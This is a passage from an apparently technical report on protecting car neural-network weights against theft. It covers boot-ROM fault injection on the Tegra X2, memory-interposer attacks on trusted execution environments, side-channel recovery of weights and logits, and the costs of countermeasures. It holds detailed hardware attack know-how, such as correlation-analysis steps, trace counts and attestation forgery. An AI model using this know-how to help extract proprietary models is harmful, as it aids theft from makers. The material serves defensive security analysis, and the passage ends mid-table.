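Tesla used the Tegra X2 in Hardware 2 and 2.5, the two Autopilot generations just before Hardware 3, and Mercedes used it in an infotainment system. Bittner and colleagues attacked the chip on a development board that anyone could buy. They found that the chip's boot ROM contained a hidden program that Nvidia uses for testing. Fuse settings disable this program in chips for customers. A voltage fault bypassed those settings, and the program then accepted unsigned code and ran it with the highest privileges.

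Bittner and colleagues read the whole boot ROM and the keys for the next stage of start-up, then decrypted that stage. They write that an attacker could go on to decrypt a manufacturer's own software. They didn't extract a neural network from a car, so the result concerns the protection around a model. It also shows why encrypting the start-up software doesn't help much if the first program that runs can access the keys.

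After the team reported the attack, Nvidia reproduced it and confirmed that it affected the X2 and earlier chips. It said all its newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. For chips already in use, it suggested covering the sensitive parts of the board with tough resin and metal shielding. Bittner and colleagues accept that this makes an attack harder, but point out that someone interested in a single device could move the chip to their own board. A thief who wants one copy of a model could do the same.

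Better protection should be built into the chip. It can monitor its own supply voltage and shut down when the voltage drops suddenly, and its boot program can repeat important checks so that skipping one instruction isn't enough to bypass them. Bittner and colleagues recommend combining the two because the monitor may miss an unusual fault. They found many of the software measures in leaked code for the X1+, an updated version of the X2's predecessor, but not in the X2 itself. These protections therefore vary by model, and a buyer can't infer them from the brand or year.

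*Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a Chaos Computer Club talk from December 2025, returned to the Tegra X2, this time in a mixed-reality headset and old Autopilot computers. According to the club's description, the speaker used fault injection to read the boot ROM, then studied the code and found a flaw in its USB recovery mode. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, and nobody can patch it.

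Fault injection takes skill and has to work on each new device, but a thief may need it only once to obtain the boot ROM code. After that, a software flaw in the code can open every other chip of the same type. A maker should therefore assume that attackers will eventually read its boot ROM, and have outside experts examine the code before the factory makes it permanent.

### Encrypted memory and trusted execution environments

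While the network is running, the processor needs access to its weights. If they are stored unencrypted in separate memory chips, someone with the right instrument can record them as they travel to the processor. Memory encryption prevents this by encrypting data as it leaves the processor and decrypting it when it returns.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) goes further. This part of a processor is meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are versions for servers, and they encrypt the protected memory. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that a particular program is running inside a genuine TEE. A maker could use attestation to send the key for its model only to a program it trusts.

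In 2025, researchers with physical access to the memory broke this protection by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and the memory. The devices used in two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap only read the memory traffic, while Battering RAM redirected memory addresses, which let an attacker corrupt protected data or replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025).

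The third attack reached the newer DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe building an interposer from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They exploited the memory's deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext.

Suppose one memory location always holds either "stop" or "yield", and the encrypted versions begin with 7F and C2 respectively. An observer who shows the car a stop sign and records 7F can recognise every later "stop" without the key. This works because there are only two possible values. A typical encrypted block is 16 bytes long and could hold sixteen 8-bit weights, which have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, far too many to list this way.

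Monitoring memory traffic is therefore a poor way to read the weights, but it can reveal keys. Chuang and colleagues monitored the traffic while Intel's software signed a message. The calculation repeatedly used values from a small table, so they could recognise the encrypted values and work out the secret signing key. They used this key to forge attestations for programs running outside any TEE. If a maker relied on attestation to decide who may receive its model, a thief could use such a forgery to have the model's decryption key sent to an ordinary computer.

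The chipmakers don't plan to fix this. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

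Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that these products are supposed to protect against physical access. The manufacturers can reply that they said in advance that physical attacks were excluded. That exclusion may be reasonable in a guarded data centre, but not in a car, where the person with physical access is the one the maker wants to keep out. Some TEE users now check that a computer is in a secure data centre before they trust it, a check that no customer's car could pass.

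These attacks don't transfer directly to vehicles, however. They targeted server processors with memory on removable modules, whereas Tesla's two recent Autopilot computers use other types of memory on the same board as the processor. Fitting an interposer there would probably take more skill. The DDR5 attack also required control of the operating system, which secure boot is meant to keep a car's owner from getting. Many car and phone chips use Arm's TrustZone, which isolates protected software but doesn't encrypt memory by itself. A designer should therefore check that a chip encrypts its memory before evaluating the strength of the encryption.

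The weakness is also avoidable. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers used stronger encryption, which Intel gave up when it expanded the protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. A car doesn't need a terabyte for its weights. The 25-megabyte sign recogniser would take up about a twentieth of the older limit, so a chipmaker could use the stronger method for the model and a faster one for everything else.

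### What the protection costs in time

Decrypting the weights once at start-up adds a delay too short for the driver to notice. At one gigabyte per second, a 100-megabyte network takes a tenth of a second. Running the whole network inside a TEE can be much slower, because many TEEs work only on the main processor and can't use the accelerator that speeds up neural networks.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Ziqi Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the increase in latency at up to 50-fold. Suppose a sign recogniser normally takes 10 milliseconds per frame, within the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames a second. A 50-fold increase would raise the processing time to half a second per frame. No maker could accept that delay in a pedestrian detector, because a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

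Developers have tried to save time by keeping only some layers in the TEE and running the rest on the accelerator. Zhang and colleagues tested several of these schemes and found them vulnerable to model theft. A thief can copy much of the network from the visible layers and use a public pre-trained model to help fill in the rest. They propose instead keeping the parts specific to the owner's model inside the TEE. In their tests, this protected the model as well as keeping all of it there did, with less than a tenth of the overhead.

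Tesla's approach of decrypting the weights inside the accelerator's protected memory looks more suitable for a car, because the network can run on the fast hardware. The maker has to choose a chip with that feature years before the car goes on sale. Even if every layer of this protection works, the running chip still has side channels.

### The objection about crash data

The Berlin team attacked Autopilot partly to test its security and partly because, they argue, the protection that keeps competitors away from Tesla's code and networks also keeps outsiders away from camera recordings and other sensor data that could help explain a crash. In their later slides, they warn that the window for independent analysis is closing.

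In a lawsuit over a crash, Tesla claimed it could not find the crash data, according to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who has also helped the Berlin team. Working from a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents, it took him minutes to find the key data, which had been marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. The case ended in a $243 million ruling against Tesla. If the computer's storage had been well encrypted, he could not have read the data from a copy of the storage chip alone.

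This is a serious objection to encrypting everything and leaving the maker with the only key, but it is not a good argument for leaving the model unprotected. Crash recordings and weights are different files, and a maker can encrypt them with different keys. Tesla's newer computer already has a separate key for the weights, so the company could in principle give an investigator access to the recordings without revealing the network. An independent body could also hold the key to a car's log, as suggested earlier for confidence scores.

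Weak protection also exposes the people in a car's recordings. The students' scrapped board still contained a video of someone who had presumably never agreed to let them watch it. If the recordings have their own key, the maker can let owners erase that key before they sell or scrap the car. This would make old recordings unreadable, including any that are marked as deleted but not yet overwritten. After a serious crash, the car should prevent the key from being erased until investigators have copied the recordings.

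## Measure what the running chip leaks about architecture and weights

Encryption protects the weights in storage and in memory, but the chip has to decrypt them before it can multiply them by the camera's pixel values. This computation affects the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Someone can record these without access to the weight file, so secure boot, key slots and protected memory don't stop the measurement.

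The chip leaks information because its circuits use energy when they switch. A register is a small store inside the processor that holds a number as ones and zeros during a calculation. Changing it from 0000 to 1111 flips four bits and draws slightly more current than changing it from 0000 to 0001, which flips one. Changing currents also produce an electromagnetic field, which a probe near the chip can pick up. The rough shape of a single trace, a recording of the current or field over time, can reveal the architecture. Recovering weights takes statistics over thousands or millions of traces, because each weight affects the signal so little.

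### What the architecture looks like from outside

Different layers leave different patterns in a trace. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a convolutional layer's many multiplications produce a repeating pattern, while ReLU produces a sharp spike and softmax a smooth curve. An attacker can use these patterns to mark where each layer begins and count the layers, and can estimate each layer's size from how long it takes. For example, with the same input, a layer with 32 windows should take roughly twice as long as one with 16.

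Chips that do many calculations at once blur these patterns but don't always hide them. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recorded the emissions of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and smart cameras, while it ran a network with two convolutional layers. Both layers stood out in the raw trace because Nvidia's software launches each one as a separate program on the graphics processor.

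Memory traffic can reveal the architecture even when the memory is encrypted, because encryption hides the contents but not necessarily the addresses. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes such an attack on specialised accelerators. When the chip reads from addresses it has just written to, a new layer has begun, since each layer's output is the next layer's input. Addresses that the chip only reads hold weights. The attacker can then measure the size of each block of memory and work out which layer would produce it.

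Take the layer from an earlier example, which slides 3 by 3 windows across a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. With one byte per number and no biases, an observer would see the chip read 3,072 bytes of input and 432 bytes of weights, then write 16,384 bytes. If the output has the same height and width as the image, the rest is simple arithmetic:

number of windows = 16,384 / (32 × 32) = 16

weights per window = 432 / 16 = 27

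The image has three colour channels, so each window covers 27/3 = 9 pixels and must be 3 by 3. Real layers can also skip pixels or shrink the image, which leaves several candidates. The layer's running time helps rule some out, because more multiplications take longer.

A program running on the same processor as a network can sometimes learn about the network's architecture without instruments. Programs often share a cache, a small and fast memory, and one program can tell from its own delays which parts of the cache another has used. An attack called Cache Telepathy used these delays to reduce the possible architectures of VGG-16, a well-known image network, from 5.4 trillion to 16, and those of the deeper ResNet-50 to 512. The attack works on ordinary processors, so it is less of a concern for a car that runs its sign recogniser on a separate accelerator.

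Keeping the architecture secret is a weak defence, as noted earlier, and a maker should assume that the thief knows the architecture. The attacks on weights described below all require that knowledge.

### Readings that ordinary software can see

An ordinary program may be able to read the chip's temperature, power use and clock frequency. DeepTheft, an attack Gao and colleagues presented in 2024, read the energy counter in Intel processors. According to Aaryan and Zhou, it took about 1,000 readings a second and used a trained model to turn them into a description of the network. It scored 99.75% for the sequence of layers and 99.60% for their settings. Many systems now reserve the energy counter for administrators, but an attacker can train the same method on clock frequency, which often remains readable.

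Aaryan and Zhou tested how much the remaining readings reveal on a workstation with an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. They ran eight workloads, four of them image-recognition networks, and recorded temperature, frequency and graphics power ten times a second for 25 seconds. A classifier trained on labelled recordings identified the workload correctly 95.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

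This result is weak evidence about production cars, which the experiment did not include. Recognising one of eight familiar programs is also much easier than working out an unknown architecture. The workstation was otherwise idle, and when a second program used the graphics card, the F1 score for telling the four networks apart fell from 0.96 to 0.58. F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, and 1 is perfect. A car's chip often runs several networks at once, so the lower score is probably the better guide.

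Such coarse readings are of little use to an owner who can attach instruments to the chip. They matter more to an attacker who gets an app onto other people's cars without physical access to the chip.

### Guess a weight, predict the leakage, compare

The usual way to recover weights is correlation analysis, which cryptographers developed to extract secret keys. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how many bits would flip if the guess were right, and checks whether the measured power rises and falls with the prediction.

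This works on neural networks because a chip can't add up a large layer in one step. It multiplies a weight by an input, adds the product to a running total called a partial sum, and overwrites the old total in the register. After two steps, the register holds

partial sum = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the attacker has already found that w₁ is 3 and now wants w₂, which is really 5. With inputs of 3 and 3, the register holds 9 (01001 in binary) after the first step. If w₂ is 5, the total changes to 24 (11000), which flips two bits. If w₂ were 4, it would change to 21 (10101), which flips three. The table shows the predictions for three guesses and four pairs of inputs, along with invented power measurements.

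| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | First partial sum | Flips if w₂ = 4 | Flips if w₂ = 5 | Flips if w₂ = 6 | Measured power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7.1 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7.9 |
| (4, 1) | 12 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9.2 |
| (1, 5) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9.8 |

Correlation is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they show no such relationship. The correlation with the measured power is −0.03 for a guess of 4, 0.99 for 5 and 0.38 for 6. The attacker picks 5, uses it to calculate the next partial sum, and moves on to w₃.

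On a real chip, thousands of other circuits switch at the same moment, so even the right guess correlates only weakly with the measurement. As a rule of thumb, halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed. The attacker also has to know the inputs and find the moment at which each partial sum changes. An attacker who can buy one car's computer can usually buy a second of the same type, load it with weights of their own choosing, and use it to find those moments.

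### BarraCUDA and Kraken

Horvath and colleagues presented BarraCUDA at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They attacked two Nvidia computers running a version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, and assumed the attacker knew its architecture. The figures below are for one image at a time.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit whole numbers |
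| Recording | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning the traces | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Traces needed for a weight | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

They recovered weights from the first two layers on the Nano and from the first layer on the Orin Nano. It isn't clear how many, because their summary lists 9,564 and 316 recovered parameters, but elsewhere they describe extracting a single window.

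The attacker has to record the traces only once, because the same set works for every weight, and can then split the calculation across many machines. At five minutes per weight, extracting all 25 million weights of a sign recogniser would take one graphics card 238 years, or 1,000 cards about 87 days. Horvath and colleagues considered a full extraction beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

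That estimate assumes that later layers are as easy to attack as the first, which isn't true for 8-bit weights. The Orin Nano multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products in a single instruction, so each new partial sum can depend on four unknown weights. Four weights have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, compared with 256 possible values for one. This problem didn't arise in the first layer of the test network, which had only one input channel. An attacker could isolate one weight by setting the other three inputs to zero, but they control only the image, not the inputs of deeper layers.

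For those layers, Horvath and colleagues suggest keeping only the traces in which the other three inputs are zero, though they didn't test this. ReLU makes zeros common. If each input were zero half the time, independently of the others, one trace in eight would be usable, and 300,000 usable traces would take 2.4 million recordings.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that also targeted the Orin Nano, but with the network running on its Tensor Cores. These units multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and larger networks usually run on them. The test network had only two layers, and the attack recovered all 288 weights of the first.

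Kraken exploits parallel computing to improve the attack. A Tensor Core in this test multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs at once. Kraken predicts the bit flips for all 16 products and adds them up, whereas an attacker who predicts them for only one product has to treat the other 15 as noise. Kraken can also combine several moments in the same trace, because a convolutional layer reuses each weight as the window moves. With three such moments combined, the correct value for one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

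It is hard to judge how much better Kraken is than BarraCUDA overall. Horvath and colleagues report Kraken's average number of traces per weight as both 300,000 and 100,000, and compare this with "millions" for BarraCUDA. But BarraCUDA also averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of computer. Kraken did get its result on faster, more parallel circuits, so a maker can't count on newer hardware to hide the signal. Like BarraCUDA's attack on multi-input layers, Kraken set three of every four inputs to zero.

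The Kraken team also measured a desktop graphics card from a metre away, through glass, while it ran a small language model. They assumed they already knew seven weights in each of three groups and looked for the eighth. After 2 million traces, the correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. That is enough to show a leak. The team says exploiting it from that distance isn't yet practical, but a thief who owns the car can measure from closer.

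### Why a whole network is harder than a few weights

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) examined whether correlation analysis could recover every layer of a trained network. They know of no attack that has done this on a device of this kind with a network of realistic depth. Their criticism of BarraCUDA carries some weight because three of them helped to develop it. They point out that BarraCUDA's test network had random weights, which the BarraCUDA paper also states, and that its researchers used the true values of earlier weights to calculate each new one. A thief has only their own earlier guesses, some of which will be wrong.

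Qaiss and colleagues simulated a perfect measurement to find out what is possible in principle. They used the known weights to calculate exactly how many bits would flip at every step and gave the attacker these noise-free numbers, which no real instrument could match. The table shows how many traces the attacker needed to make a copy as accurate as the original.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Traces needed |
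| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

Under the same conditions, fewer than ten traces reveal the secret key of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting files. The copies in the table also contained errors, and even 150,000 traces weren't enough to recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so the large difference between them comes mainly from depth. The failed ResNet-18 attempt took about 2,400 hours on graphics cards, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

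In the simulation of VGG-11, deeper layers needed more traces. The second layer took 500, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The BarraCUDA team had expected no increase, because the attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs.

Correlation analysis needs inputs that vary, and a classifier gradually reduces variation from layer to layer. Photographs of stop signs differ in light, angle and background, but the last layers produce similar values for all of them because the network is trained to classify them the same way. ReLU also turns many values into zero. If a weight's input is zero in every trace, the product of the two is also zero, and no measurement can reveal the weight. Qaiss and colleagues found that photographs worked better than random pixels in nearly every layer, probably because they keep the deeper values more varied. For convolutional layers, it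 also helped to choose the window position with the most varied inputs for each weight. Without this step, even 40,000 traces were not enough to copy VGG-11.

Rounding is the other obstacle. The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced further apart as they get larger. The gap is about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1, and about 0.008 between 8 and 16. Suppose the partial sum is 8, the input is 1, and the attacker wants to know whether the weight is 0.5 or the next possible value, 0.5005. The new total would be 8.5 or 8.5005, but the chip can't store 8.5005 and rounds it to 8.5. The attacker would therefore predict the same bit flips for either weight.

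Another input might make the two totals round to different values, but such inputs become rare as the partial sum grows. Neighbouring guesses gave the same partial sum for about half the inputs at the second weight in a window, and for close to 100% of inputs at weights much later in the sum.

Moderate noise raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network from 5,000 to between 200,000 and 400,000. To estimate a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues simulated BarraCUDA's test and raised the noise until their success rate matched BarraCUDA's. With random weights, and when given the correct earlier values, the attack recovered 85.8% of the first layer's 864 weights. They then tested a trained EfficientNet with real images, and the attack had to rely on its own earlier guesses. With 12.24 million traces, it recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, and 1.7% of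 the second layer's.

This is strong evidence that BarraCUDA as published can't copy a deep camera network, but weaker evidence that no attack can. The noise level is an estimate from one set of measurements, and the simulated attacker used one partial sum at a time, whereas Kraken combines many. The simulation also covered only 16-bit floating-point networks, while a camera network in a car often uses 8-bit whole numbers. The Orin Nano adds the products of such numbers in a 32-bit register without rounding, which largely removes one of the two main obstacles within a layer. Qaiss and colleagues say whole-number networks may be easier to attack and leave the question to future work.

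Small networks are at greater risk because they have few layers. The earlier example network, which uses 20 sensor values to judge whether the road is slippery, has 672 weights apart from its biases if it has 32 hidden neurons and one output. At five minutes per weight, recovering them would take 56 hours on one graphics card. BarraCUDA couldn't recover biases from 8-bit networks because the biases were 32-bit numbers with too many possible values. But a thief who had all the weights could probably estimate the 33 missing biases from the network's answers.

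### What an imperfect copy is worth

A copy with many slightly wrong weights can still work well. If the right result before ReLU is −0.2 and the copy calculates −0.3, ReLU turns both into zero. Rounding also removes small errors. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the partial sums usually became identical again within a few additions.

The copy made from 5,000 noise-free traces was also as useful as the original for designing adversarial examples, so an attacker doesn't need an exact copy for reconnaissance.

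Some errors do matter. When every input to a layer is zero or positive, reversing the signs of all the weights in a window hardly changes the pattern of bit flips, so the attacker may recover a weight of 5 as −5. In the last layer, this makes the copy consistently wrong about one class. With a few labelled photographs of each road sign, the attacker can find the affected class and change the weights back.

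An attacker who recovers only some of the layers can keep those and train the rest on labelled images. They can usually tell where the extraction fails, because the best guess no longer stands out from the others. Qaiss and colleagues found that the more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed to match the original's accuracy, and the better the copy's adversarial examples worked on the original. A car that shows only hard labels could still supply the labels for this training, so a maker should assess measurement and queries together.

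The saving may be smaller in practice. Qaiss and colleagues trained the missing layers on the same public images used to train the original networks, but a thief wouldn't have a maker's private training data. They also compared the result with copies trained from scratch, but a thief could instead start from a public pre-trained network, which would also save images. And with realistic noise, the attack got only a third of the first layer right, so a thief would have little to start training from.

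### What countermeasures cost

Masking splits each secret number into random parts that add up to it. For a weight of 5, the chip might use 23 and −18 in one run and −7 and 12 in the next. It multiplies both parts by the input and keeps the two results separate, so no register holds a value that depends on the weight alone. An attacker who predicts the bit flips for a weight of 5 finds no match.

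Computing with two parts takes at least twice as many multiplications. The sign recogniser from the earlier example, which takes 10 milliseconds per frame, would need about 20, still within its limit of 33. But ReLU's output depends on whether the total is positive, and checking this without joining the parts takes extra steps in every layer. Horvath and colleagues warn that the loss of speed might be unacceptable in real-time systems, though they don't measure it. Masking can also fail if the attacker combines the leakage from both parts, which takes more traces.

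Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications in every run. If nine multiplications happen in random order, a given moment in the trace shows the weight the attacker wants in only one run out of nine. The correlation falls to about a ninth, so the attacker needs about 81 times as many traces, or 24 million instead of 300,000. Adding up the signal from all nine moments would reduce this to about 2.7 million. The number could be higher in practice, because each order also produces different partial sums, which the attacker can't predict. Shuffling adds no multiplications, but it may slow the accelerator, because much of an accelerator's speed comes from reading numbers in a fixed order.

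A carmaker may be unable to add either measure by itself. On Nvidia's computers, the programs that run each layer come from Nvidia's own software, and the BarraCUDA team had to reverse-engineer them because the source code wasn't available. Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, which a carmaker can't do. The carmaker should therefore ask its chip supplier about both measures before choosing a chip.

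A measure with less overhead changes only the start of each sum. The chip starts with the bias in the register instead of zero, so the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together. With about 35,000 candidates for each, that makes about 1.2 billion combinations. Horvath and colleagues suggest this for 16-bit networks, where it should add almost no overhead. It doesn't work on the Orin Nano, because the biases there are floating-point numbers and the register holds whole numbers.

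Parallel hardware is a poor defence. When the BarraCUDA team had the Orin Nano process 16 images at once instead of one, the number of threads, or separate strands of calculation, rose 14-fold, but the number of traces needed to recover a weight rose only from 300,000 to 500,000. This is partly because the chip can't run all these threads at the same time. Kraken even gains information from parallel work. Metal shielding should stop measurements from a distance, but an owner with the computer on a workbench can remove it.

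Restricting what software can read is cheaper but protects only against software. The maker can't switch off the temperature sensors, because the chip needs them to avoid overheating. Aaryan and Zhou recommend giving the programs that manage heat full access while an entertainment app gets delayed or coarser values, or none. They also simulated several restrictions by altering the attacker's recordings:

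| Restriction | F1 score for identifying eight workloads |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.96 |
| Random noise added to temperatures | 0.95–0.96 |
| No graphics power readings | 0.84 |
| No graphics power, rounded temperatures, one reading per second | 0.82 |

Blurring one reading hardly helps when others carry the same information. Even with the strictest combination of defenses, the attacker scored far above the 0.13 expected from guessing. A maker should list every such reading, as it does the model's outputs, and block those that apps don't need.

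### Test the leak before paying to reduce it

A maker can find out whether its chip leaks with far fewer traces than a thief needs to recover the weights, because it can load any weights it likes. The Horvath and colleagues team behind BarraCUDA used a standard test for this. They recorded one set of traces with a weight held constant and another in which that weight changed randomly from run to run, with the same inputs throughout. If the chip didn't leak, the two sets would look alike. At each moment in the trace, the test calculates

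t = (average of set A − average of set B) / √(variance of A / n + variance of B / n)

where n is the number of traces in each set. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates a leak. The BarraCUDA team detected the first weight and the bias of a window with 30,000 and 37,000 traces, although recovering a weight took up to 20 million.

Passing this test doesn't prove that a chip is safe. Suppose the averages are 50.0 and 50.1, and each set has a variance of 16. With 30,000 traces per set, t is about 3.1 in size and the chip passes, but with 100,000, t is about 5.6 and it fails. The maker should choose the number of traces before starting, based on how long a thief might be willing to record, and repeat the test with each countermeasure switched on. Comparing the results shows how much protection each countermeasure adds in return for the speed it takes away.

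## Test whether measurement brings back the withheld scores

A sign recogniser that outputs only the word "stop" still has to compute a logit for every class to find the largest. Someone who measures the chip may be able to recover those logits, and outputting only the label would then protect the model no better than outputting the full list of scores.

Logits are in some ways an easier target than weights. A recogniser for 43 signs has 43 logits, but it may have millions of weights. The same image also produces the same logits each time, so an attacker can show it to the chip repeatedly and average the measurements to reduce noise. Because the logits all appear at the end of the computation, the attacker doesn't have to work through the layers one by one.

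### Reading logits from a microcontroller

In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023) recovered logits from the electromagnetic emissions of a microcontroller, a small processor that does its calculations largely one after another. The microcontroller ran a network that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes and uses 8-bit numbers throughout. The attack targeted the softmax step in NNOM, the open-source microcontroller framework used to run the network.

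NNOM begins this step by searching for the largest logit. It starts from −257, which is lower than any 8-bit value, then loads each logit in turn and compares it with the largest so far. For the clean stop sign in the earlier example, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the processor would compare 4 with −257, then 2 with 4, then 1 with 4. Every logit, including those of the losing classes, passes through a register, and the emissions depend on the logit's bits.

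To interpret the emissions, the attacker needs a copy of the device on which they can run software they choose. Coqueret and colleagues recorded 1.9 million traces with known logits and trained models to match each trace to one of the 256 possible logit values. A classifier normally produces one high logit and many low ones, so high values would have been rare in the training data. The researchers therefore changed NNOM's code on the copy to make every value equally common.

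They compared three kinds of model on new traces:

| Model | Logits recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Template (average trace and typical noise for each value) | About 66% after 11 traces; one of the ten logits never |
| Logistic regression | About 80% after 10 traces |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | All ten within 5 traces |

A random guess would be right 0.4% of the time. A few traces are enough because their evidence multiplies. If each trace makes the right value three times as likely as the next most likely value, five traces make it 243 times as likely.

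At 30 frames a second, recording 1.9 million training traces would take about 18 hours. The attacker does this once for each combination of chip and framework. Recovering the logits for 45,000 photographs would then take about two hours. The attacker may learn more than the maker withheld, because NNOM's softmax ignores any logit more than 8 below the largest, while the search for the largest loads every logit.

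Coqueret and colleagues used the recovered logits to design adversarial examples on the target itself. Their method makes one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compares the results:

slope = (score with brighter pixel − score with darker pixel) / (2 × change in brightness)

The slope shows which way to change the pixel. A hard label would nearly always be the same both times, so the attacker would rarely learn anything from it. The method takes up to 10,000 steps per image at five traces per step, or up to 50,000 traces per image.

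All the resulting examples fooled the target, compared with 56.6% of those designed on a substitute model trained on the target's labels. This comparison favors the measurement attack, because an example developed on the target fools it by definition, and in some cases 10,000 steps weren't enough to find one. The changes to the images were also about 30% larger than with the substitute. Coqueret and colleagues didn't try methods that design adversarial examples from the target's labels alone, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker needs the logits.

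Recovering a sign recogniser's scores may help an attacker only modestly. In earlier tests by Juuti and colleagues, scores barely improved a copy's agreement with the target and helped somewhat more with targeted attacks. Coqueret and colleagues also suggest using recovered logits in attacks that calculate a network's weights. That looks unlikely to work here, because the attack by Jagielski and colleagues needs 64-bit logits and the recovered logits have only 256 levels.

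Other researchers have found that measurements can replace withheld scores. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the power consumption of small processors to work out whether a particular image was in the training data. The attacker sees none of the model's output, including the label. The paper measures success as the probability that the attack ranks a random training image above a random image from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5. With fully connected networks, the attack scored higher than one that saw the output labels on three of four image collections (0.907 against 0.896 on one of them) and lower on the fourth (0.796 against 0.814).

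### Skipping the softmax

A maker that needs only a label can leave out the softmax, since the class with the largest logit always has the largest score. This saves a little time and removes some calculations that might leak. But Coqueret and colleagues used a leak in the search for the largest logit, which a program that outputs only a label still has to perform.

The maker could instead compare each logit with the largest so far as soon as the last layer computes it, so the chip never stores the whole list. Each logit would still exist briefly in a register as the final partial sum, so this moves the leak to an earlier step. The leak may be harder to measure there, especially if an accelerator computes all 43 logits at once and passes on only the number of the winning class. A maker should prefer that design but test it before relying on it.

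Removing the leak would require finding the largest logit without ever holding any logit whole. With masking, the chip might store a logit of 4 as 9 and −5, and a logit of 2 as −3 and 5. Subtracting the second pair from the first, part by part, gives 12 and −10. Their sum is positive, so the first logit is larger, but the chip has to determine the sign of the sum without adding the two parts.

Researchers have built circuits for this purpose. *MaskedNet* (2019) describes one that finds the winning class from split logits. *BoMaNet* (2020) extends masking to the whole network and adds a special circuit for finding the largest value. The design takes up 5.9 times the chip area of the unprotected one. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) reports that a fully masked network withstood tests with up to 2 million traces. A carmaker might mask only the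 last step to save chip area, but the hidden layers would still leak.

### Reading only whether a neuron is on

The same group later developed an attack that needs neither the logits nor a copy of the device for training. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues describe it in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024; published in a journal in 2026). For each neuron, they read only whether ReLU passed its number on or replaced it with zero.

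The first bit of a 32-bit number shows whether it is negative. The attacked ReLU code copies this bit into all 32 positions, then uses the result to keep the number or set it to zero. This takes the same time for every number, which protects against timing attacks. But the copying produces 32 ones for a negative number and 32 zeros otherwise, and such a large difference is probably easy to measure. A clustering program sorts the traces into two groups by similarity, without needing examples labeled "on" or "off".

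The program put 85.9% of single traces in the right group. Combining seven traces raised this to over 99%, and 13 traces to 99.9%.

These readings let the attacker find critical points, the inputs at which a neuron switches on or off. With x₂ held at zero, the earlier neuron max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12) is off at x₁ = 0 and on at x₁ = 10. The attacker halves the interval repeatedly, finds the neuron on at 5, off at 2.5, off at 3.75 and on at 4.375, and closes in on the critical point at 4, which labels alone don't reveal.

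The attacker collects enough critical points to calculate each neuron's weights up to an unknown factor, then moves on to the next layer. Each reading belongs to a known neuron, so the attacker does not need to sort the points by neuron. The readings also make the signs easier to find, because all neurons in a layer run the same ReLU code. The attacker can sort their traces together and then only has to decide which group means "on". For a layer of 256 neurons, this leaves two possibilities to test instead of about 10⁷⁷, and the wrong one makes the next layer's equations inconsistent. For persistent neurons, which almost never switch off, the attacker calculates the weights from critical points in the next layer.

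The last layer has no ReLU, so there is no on/off state to read. Coqueret and colleagues trained that layer on the target's hard labels instead. They report these results for two networks that classify small photographs:

| | Shortened MobileNetv1 | Fully connected network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 5,234 | 1.7 million |
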